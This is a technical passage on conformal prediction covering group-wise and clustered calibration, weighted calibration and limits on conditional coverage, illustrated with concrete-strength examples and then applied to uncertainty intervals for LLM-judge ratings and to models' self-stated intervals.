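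The high-strength group needs a ninth calibration case to get a finite interval. Because the group makes up 5% of cases, the engineer would need about 180 calibration cases to get nine from it on average, and would still get fewer than nine about 45% of the time. Being 95% sure of at least nine would take 286 cases. Deliberately testing more high-strength mixes is much cheaper, and it doesn't harm Mondrian calibration because each group's threshold uses only that group's cases.

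Groups just above the minimum still have unpredictable coverage. Ding and colleagues calculate that a class with ten calibration cases has an 11% chance of true coverage below 80%. Among 100 such classes, about 11 would have coverage below 80% with a given calibration set, even though each is guaranteed 90% coverage on average across calibration sets.

### Pooling similar groups

Groups whose errors have similar distributions can share a threshold. Ding and colleagues propose clustered conformal prediction for classifiers with hundreds of classes, where a single threshold can leave some classes badly covered. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a single threshold calibrated on 50,000 images gave 89.8% coverage overall, but 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos.

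The method first sets aside part of the calibration data. It computes several quantiles of each class's scores in that part, from the median to the 90% point, and uses a standard clustering algorithm to group classes with similar quantiles. It then uses the rest of the calibration data to set one threshold per cluster. Classes with fewer than nine cases in the first part are too small to cluster, so they get the threshold for the whole dataset.

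Each cluster has the full 90% coverage guarantee, but the guarantee for a single class depends on how similar the score distributions of the classes in its cluster are. If their distribution functions never differ by more than ε, every class in the cluster has coverage of at least 1 − α − ε.

Ding and colleagues compared the three approaches on four image datasets. The table gives the average distance between a class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points, with the average number of labels per set in brackets. The iNaturalist data contain 663 families of plants and animals with very unequal numbers of images.

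| Dataset and average calibration cases per class | One threshold | One per class | One per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10 | 5.2 (1.9) | 7.7 (354) | 4.9 (2.5) |
| ImageNet, 50 | 5.3 (1.9) | 3.4 (5.1) | 3.1 (2.6) |
| iNaturalist, 10 | 7.0 (3.1) | 8.7 (469) | 6.9 (3.1) |
| iNaturalist, 50 | 7.0 (3.2) | 5.8 (149) | 5.7 (3.7) |
| iNaturalist, 75 | 7.0 (3.2) | 4.8 (55) | 5.3 (3.8) |

With ten cases per class, separate thresholds gave sets of 469 labels out of 663, which are too large to be useful. Many classes had too few cases for a finite threshold, so they were included in every set. Their coverage was therefore 100%, which counts as ten points away from the target. Clustering hardly improved on a single threshold with so few cases, presumably because most classes were too small to cluster. It helped most with 20 to 75 cases per class. Ding and colleagues advise using a single threshold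 when most classes have fewer than ten cases, and separate thresholds when the rarest class has at least about 100.

They suggest that the same approach could work for groups defined by inputs, which a regression problem would need. Suppose the engineer pools the eight high-strength mixes with a much larger group of similar mixes whose noise has a standard deviation of 9 megapascals instead of 10. The shared interval would extend about 14.8 megapascals either side of the prediction and cover 86% of the high-strength mixes. That is below 90%, but far above the 61% from a correction shared with ordinary concrete.

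However, eight scores are too few to identify from the data which group is similar. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* also tests pooling by a known hierarchy of classes. For concrete, the groups could be based on cement type. Forming them this way requires no calibration data, but coverage then depends on whether mixes with the same type of cement have similar errors.

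For classification, prediction sets can also be made smaller without pooling. In *Conformal Prediction for Class-wise Coverage via Augmented Label Rank Calibration*, Shi, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) include a label only if it passes its class threshold and is among the classifier's top k labels for that input. For example, if the true label falls outside the top five in 4% of a class's cases, the class threshold can miss a further 6% and total coverage will still be at least 90%. On four datasets, this method produced sets that were 26% smaller on average than those from ordinary class-specific calibration. Because it ranks labels, it does not apply directly to intervals for a continuous target.

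### Why no method can cover every input

Smaller and smaller groups would seem to lead towards 90% coverage for each individual recipe. Without assumptions about how strength depends on the recipe, though, no method can guarantee this and still give useful intervals. Vovk proved one version of the result, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a short proof. It applies when the inputs are continuous, so that no exact recipe ever occurs twice:

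1. Pick any recipe x and any strength, however absurd, such as 500 megapascals.
2. Imagine a second population that is the same as the real one, except that one case in a million has exactly recipe x and a strength of 500. In this population, recipe x always gives 500. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for every recipe in every population must therefore include 500 in its interval for x at least 90% of the time.
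3. A sample of 100 cases from the second population contains one of the added cases with a probability of at most 0.01%. Otherwise, it looks just like a sample from the real population. The method must therefore include 500 at least 89.99% of the time in the real population too.
4. The added cases can be as rare as we like, so the probability in the real population is at least 90%. The same argument applies to every other strength.

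The interval for x must therefore be infinitely long on average. This is no better than ignoring the data and answering "any strength" for a random 90% of mixes. The same is true when the real population is perfectly smooth, because the method must also work for populations that are not.

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) examined whether the problem remains under a weaker guarantee, which requires coverage of 1 − α in every possible subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. One easy way to achieve this is to lower the overall miss rate to αδ. Even if all the misses fell in one subgroup of share δ, its miss rate would be only α. But 90% coverage in every subgroup of 5% or more would then require 99.5% coverage overall. With normal errors, the intervals would be 71% wider than ordinary 90% intervals,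 and they would need at least 199 calibration cases to be finite. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better for all such subgroups at once.

Guaranteeing coverage for every possible subgroup is difficult because the subgroups include arbitrary collections of unrelated recipes. A short list of groups fixed in advance avoids this problem, because each group can have enough calibration cases. The groups may overlap. If a mix is both high-strength and less than a week old, the engineer can compute a threshold for each group and use the wider interval, which preserves the guarantee for both. Coverage can still be uneven within a group. For example, the intervals may almost always miss the strengths of a few unusual recipes in the high-strength group.

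### When the calibration mix differs from the mix in use

An engineer who tests extra high-strength mixes ends up with a calibration set that no longer resembles the plant's output. Separate thresholds are unaffected, but a single threshold needs weights. If a group makes up a share π_g of the cases in use and ρ_g of the calibration population, each of its calibration cases gets the weight w = π_g/ρ_g. The threshold for a new input x is then the smallest t for which

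$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbb{1}\{S_i \le t\} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i + w(x)\Big)$$

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal threshold. The term w(x) accounts for the new case, as the n + 1 does in the ordinary formula. The marginal guarantee still holds if the weights are exactly right, the calibration cases are independent draws, and the calibration cases in each group are otherwise like those the model is used on.

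Suppose half of 100 calibration mixes are high-strength, compared with 5% of the mixes the plant makes. Each ordinary mix gets a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and each high-strength mix 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. In the earlier example with one width for all mixes, an unweighted threshold based on plenty of data would be 13.1 megapascals and cover 98% of the plant's mixes. Weighting lowers the threshold to 8.6 megapascals and overall coverage to 90%. It also lowers coverage of the high-strength mixes back to 61%, because the weights restore the imbalance that caused their low coverage.

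Weighting in the other direction, toward the rare group, can require more weight than a small calibration set contains. If the plant switches to making half of its concrete high-strength, but only 5% of the calibration population was, each high-strength case in the calibration set has a weight of 10. With 95 ordinary cases and five high-strength ones, the total weight is 100. For a new high-strength mix, the scores at or below the threshold must have a combined weight of at least 0.9 × (100 + 10) = 99, so the threshold is at least the largest of the five high-strength scores. With 96 ordinary cases and four high-strength ones, drawn from a population with 4% high-strength mixes, the required weight is 101.25. This exceeds the total of 100, so the interval is infinite.

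In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) preferentially assign labelled examples of rare classes to the training set, where they can improve the classifier, and then reweight the calibration set to keep the coverage guarantee. This suits problems where the main weakness is a poor model for rare cases. But it leaves fewer rare cases for calibration, so a user who needs a separate guarantee for each rare class would have to assign more of them to the calibration set instead.

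Coverage can miss its target if the weights assume the wrong share for each group. If the engineer assumes that 5% of mixes are high-strength but the share in use rises to 20%, intervals that extend 8.6 megapascals either side cover 85% of all mixes instead of 90%. A separate threshold for each group would keep coverage at 90% whatever the share, provided that each group has enough calibration cases and the errors within it do not change.

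## An application to scores given by AI judges

Developers often grade AI output with a second language model, known as an AI judge, because human grading is slower and costs more. The judge reads a summary or an answer and rates it, usually from 1 to 5. Its rating is a prediction of the rating a person would give, so it can have a prediction interval like any other regression output.

These intervals often have to come from small, uneven datasets. People must label the calibration cases, and some labelled sets contain only about 200. Human ratings can also bunch at a few values, which makes intervals look better than they are. If people give 92 of every 100 summaries a 5, an interval containing only 5 has zero width and 92% coverage even if the judge's ratings are random, but it misses every bad summary.

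### From a judge's rating to an interval

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, built intervals for three judges, including GPT-4o mini. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The judge writes out its reasoning about a text and then gives a rating from 1 to 5.
2. A script finds the rating in the judge's output and records the log-probability of each of the five possible ratings at that position. It merges equivalents such as "2" and "two".
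3. A much smaller model uses these five numbers as features to predict an interval for the human rating, with conformal calibration.
4. The ends of the interval move to ratings that people could actually have given.

Sheng and colleagues compared nine methods for the third step and found that R2CCP (regression-to-classification conformal prediction) best balanced coverage and interval width. R2CCP divides the rating scale into bins, trains a small neural network to predict the probability of each bin, and joins the results into a density curve. Calibration sets a minimum density, and the interval spans all the ratings where the curve is at or above that minimum.

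Two of the other methods used the judge's probabilities directly, starting at its most probable rating and adding neighbouring ones. This worked badly when the judge was biased. GPT-4o mini's fluency ratings for news summaries differed from the human ratings by about two points on average, and the nominal 90% intervals from one of these methods covered only 14% of the human ratings. R2CCP learned to correct the bias from the labelled cases, and the midpoints of its intervals were about half a point from the human ratings.

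### Rounding to possible ratings

In the two summary datasets, the target is the average of three people's ratings, so it can only be a multiple of one third. In the four reasoning datasets, it is a whole number. Sheng and colleagues round each end of an interval to the nearest possible rating. On the whole-number scale, for example, an interval from 1.7 to 3.8 becomes 2 to 4. The lower end moves inward but excludes no possible rating, and the upper end moves outward to include 4. Rounding therefore cannot reduce coverage, and the average width barely changes because some ends move inward and others outward.

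The table gives R2CCP results with GPT-4o mini as the judge and a nominal level of 90%. Sheng and colleagues averaged them over 30 random splits, each with half of the cases for calibration and half for testing.

| Dataset and quality rated | Cases | Mean width | Coverage | Coverage after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, consistency | 1,600 | 0.69 | 90.9% | 92.2% |
| SummEval, coherence | 1,600 | 2.62 | 89.6% | 92.8% |
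| SummEval, fluency | 1,600 | 0.92 | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| SummEval, relevance | 1,600 | 1.97 | 89.7% | 93.4% |
| DialSumm, consistency | 1,400 | 1.84 | 90.1% | 93.3% |
| DialSumm, coherence | 1,400 | 1.63 | 90.2% | 93.4% |
| DialSumm, fluency | 1,400 | 1.14 | 89.6% | 93.3% |
| DialSumm, relevance | 1,400 | 1.72 | 90.1% | 93.7% |
| CosmosQA, overall | about 200 | 3.09 | 86.8% | 90.3% |
| DROP, overall | about 200 | 2.54 | 86.7% | 90.5% |
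| e-SNLI, overall | about 200 | 2.20 | 88.0% | 92.4% |
| GSM8K, overall | about 200 | 2.43 | 84.7% | 86.8% |

Coverage before rounding was close to 90% for summaries but too low on all four reasoning datasets. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the calibration sets were too small, but that should make split conformal coverage more variable without lowering its average. A more likely cause is that they used the same cases to train the small model and set its threshold, since the paper describes only a calibration half and a test half. Average coverage also rose when they used more of the calibration half, which is consistent with overfitting. Another method, based on histograms, covered only 56% of the human ratings on e-SNLI.

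Coverage on these small datasets also varied between splits, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points. With 100 calibration cases and 100 test cases, sampling alone would give about 4 points.

Sheng and colleagues do not report how the human ratings are distributed, so bunching may explain some of the narrow intervals. They found that intervals calibrated on one of the two summary datasets worked badly on the other. Consistency intervals calibrated on SummEval covered only 18% of the human ratings on DialSumm, or 31% after rounding. Coverage on the new dataset was often higher when the calibration ratings were less skewed.

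They also built intervals around the rating of one randomly chosen person. For coherence on SummEval, these intervals were 2.00 points wide with 95.6% coverage, while the judge's were 2.65 points wide with 89.9% coverage on the same split. On DialSumm, the judge's intervals were narrower for all four qualities. The comparison favours the human rater because that person's rating is part of the average to be predicted. Even so, an interval about two points wide may largely reflect disagreement between people.

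### Judges that see images

In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), the judges rated 5,717 answers to questions about images, drawn from 14 tasks. One person had also rated each answer, and these human ratings were uneven: 11% were 1, 12% were 2, 22% were 3, 31% were 4 and 23% were 5. The table compares eight conformal methods and a constant-width baseline for one judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B, over ten random splits. Each split had about 2,860 cases available for calibration.

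| Method | Coverage | Mean width | Coverage after rounding | Width after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2CCP | 90.0% | 3.05 | 98.1% | 3.60 |
| Conditional histograms | 88.0% | 2.97 | 96.5% | 3.43 |
| Boosted local calibration | 86.3% | 3.02 | 97.7% | 3.51 |
| Constant width | 89.5% | 3.23 | 99.0% | 3.78 |
| Kernel-weighted errors | 89.4% | 3.21 | 98.8% | 3.71 |
| Boosted quantile regression | 87.8% | 3.54 | 99.7% | 3.93 |
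| Conformalized quantile regression | 99.6% | 3.95 | 100% | 4.00 |
| The same, each end separately | 99.6% | 3.95 | 100% | 4.00 |
| Ordinal prediction sets | 99.9% | 3.99 | 99.9% | 3.99 |

A scale from 1 to 5 is four points wide, so a width of 3.05 is 76% of it. The paper gives 61% because it divides by five. An interval of this width might run from 1.9 to 4.95 and contain the ratings 2, 3 and 4. Rounding made the intervals wider here, apparently because Kumar and colleagues always moved the ends outward. After rounding, 69% of the R2CCP intervals covered the whole scale.

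The rating counts allow a comparison with intervals that ignore the judge. Giving every answer the interval from 2 to 5 would cover 89% of the human ratings. Widening that interval to the whole scale for a random 83% of answers would raise coverage to 98.1%, with an average width of 3.83. The rounded R2CCP intervals had the same coverage and were only 6% narrower, so the judge's output contributed little.

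Weak features also explain why the intervals from quantile regression covered nearly the whole scale. If the features carry little information about the rating, the fitted quantiles are almost the same for every answer. People gave more than 5% of the answers a 1 and more than 5% a 5, so the 0.05 quantile of their ratings is 1 and the 0.95 quantile is 5.

Calibration cannot shorten this interval. Shortening it would require about 90% of the nonconformity scores to be negative, but 34% of the answers are rated 1 or 5, which puts them exactly at one end of the interval and makes their scores zero.

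R2CCP does not have to leave 5% of ratings outside each end of its intervals, so most of its misses can fall among the rarest ratings. Before rounding, its intervals covered 53% of the answers that people rated 1, but more than 98% of those rated 3 or 4. The judge also overrated the worst answers by about 1.7 points on average. Someone using this judge to catch bad answers would need separate calibration for low ratings, which would widen the intervals further.

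### Tasks, labels and combined judges

When Kumar and colleagues fitted R2CCP to each task separately, the average interval width before rounding ranged from 2.08 for judging how images look to 3.50 for questions about infographics. The correlation between judge and human ratings did not predict the width well. Questions about charts had the highest correlation, 0.51, but a width of 3.08, while one task based on Wikipedia images had a correlation of 0.16 and a width of 2.38.

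A simple calculation makes this less surprising. If a model predicts normally distributed ratings with correlation ρ, the standard deviation of its errors is √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the ratings. At ρ = 0.51, this is only 14% lower than with no judge, so the interval width depends mainly on how much the human ratings vary. Halving the width would require a correlation of about 0.87.

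The same judge did better on Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions with ratings averaged across several people. The correlation was 0.91, and R2CCP intervals had 89.9% coverage with an average width of 0.68. Kumar and colleagues attribute the narrower intervals mainly to cleaner labels and a better-defined task. Results also depended on the judge. Phi-4, a general-purpose model with about twice as many parameters, had a correlation of only 0.13 on a sample of the captions, and its intervals were 3.60 wide.

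The bunching of ratings probably helped as well, although Kumar and colleagues describe the Polaris ratings as more balanced. LLaVA-Critic matched the human rating for 99.6% of the captions rated 1, at most 64% of those at any other rating, and 81% overall. At least 47% of the captions must therefore have been rated 1. The average width may be a poor guide to the width for a caption of middling quality.

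Adding more judges did not help in this study. Features from all three judges gave intervals with a width of 3.14, compared with 2.85 for the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) instead averages the endpoints of the judges' intervals, giving more reliable judges more weight, and calibrates the result on a separate 10% of the data. In a dataset of 200 cases, that is only 20 cases, too few for predictable coverage.

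*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) uses a simpler method that needs no second model. It calibrates the absolute difference between the judge's and human ratings, then includes every whole-number rating within that distance of the judge's. LLaVA-Critic was within one point of the human rating for 76% of the image answers and within two points for 92%, so a 90% set would need a distance of two. A judge rating of 5 would give the set 3 to 5, but a rating of 3 would give the whole scale, from 1 to 5.

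### Intervals that a model states in words

A language model can also state an interval directly, without labelled cases. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested such intervals on FermiEval, a set of estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten, and each model gave a lower and an upper power. Intervals meant to contain the answer 99% of the time did so only about 65% of the time on average.

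Requesting a higher confidence level barely changed the intervals' coverage. GPT-4o mini's intervals had 63% coverage at a nominal 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model answers as if it had access to only part of its own distribution of plausible answers, which would limit coverage at any requested level. This hypothesis fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

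They then corrected the intervals with 500 labelled questions, using the same score as conformalized quantile regression, and tested them on 500 others. For example, a correction of two orders of magnitude turns an interval from 10³ to 10⁵ into one from 10¹ to 10⁷. Coverage came close to the nominal level for all the models. The interval score improved by 25% at the 90% level and by 59% at the 99% level. As an alternative for GPT-4o mini, they built intervals from the probabilities of its possible answers, much as the judge studies do. Without conformal calibration, these intervals had 85% coverage at the nominal 90% level and 90% coverage at the nominal 99% level.

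Newer models still state intervals that are too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 forecasting questions and let them search news articles. Coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models generally did better than their predecessors. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

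### When an interval is narrow enough

An interval can support a decision if every rating in it would lead to the same action. If a team releases answers rated 3 or higher, it can act on an interval from 3 to 5 but not on one from 2 to 3, even though the second is narrower. An interval's position therefore matters as well as its width. Many of the SummEval consistency intervals were probably narrow enough for such a rule. Of the rounded intervals for answers about images, only 0.5% were at most one point wide, and 69% covered the whole scale, so they could not support any decision.

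Kumar and colleagues recommend ranking answers or comparing them in pairs when intervals are wide. But their highest correlation for any task with LLaVA-Critic was 0.51, so the judge's scores are weak evidence about which of two answers is better. If the ratings were normally distributed, the judge would put two random answers in the right order about 67% of the time. Comparing two AI systems' average scores over many answers is more promising because random errors partly cancel, but a bias that affects one system more than the other would remain.

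The nominal 90% coverage is also an average over all the intervals, so the narrow ones that lead to automatic decisions may have lower coverage. A team can check the narrow intervals on labelled cases not used for training or calibration. To be 95% sure that their coverage is at least 90%, it again needs 29 cases with no misses or 46 with one.
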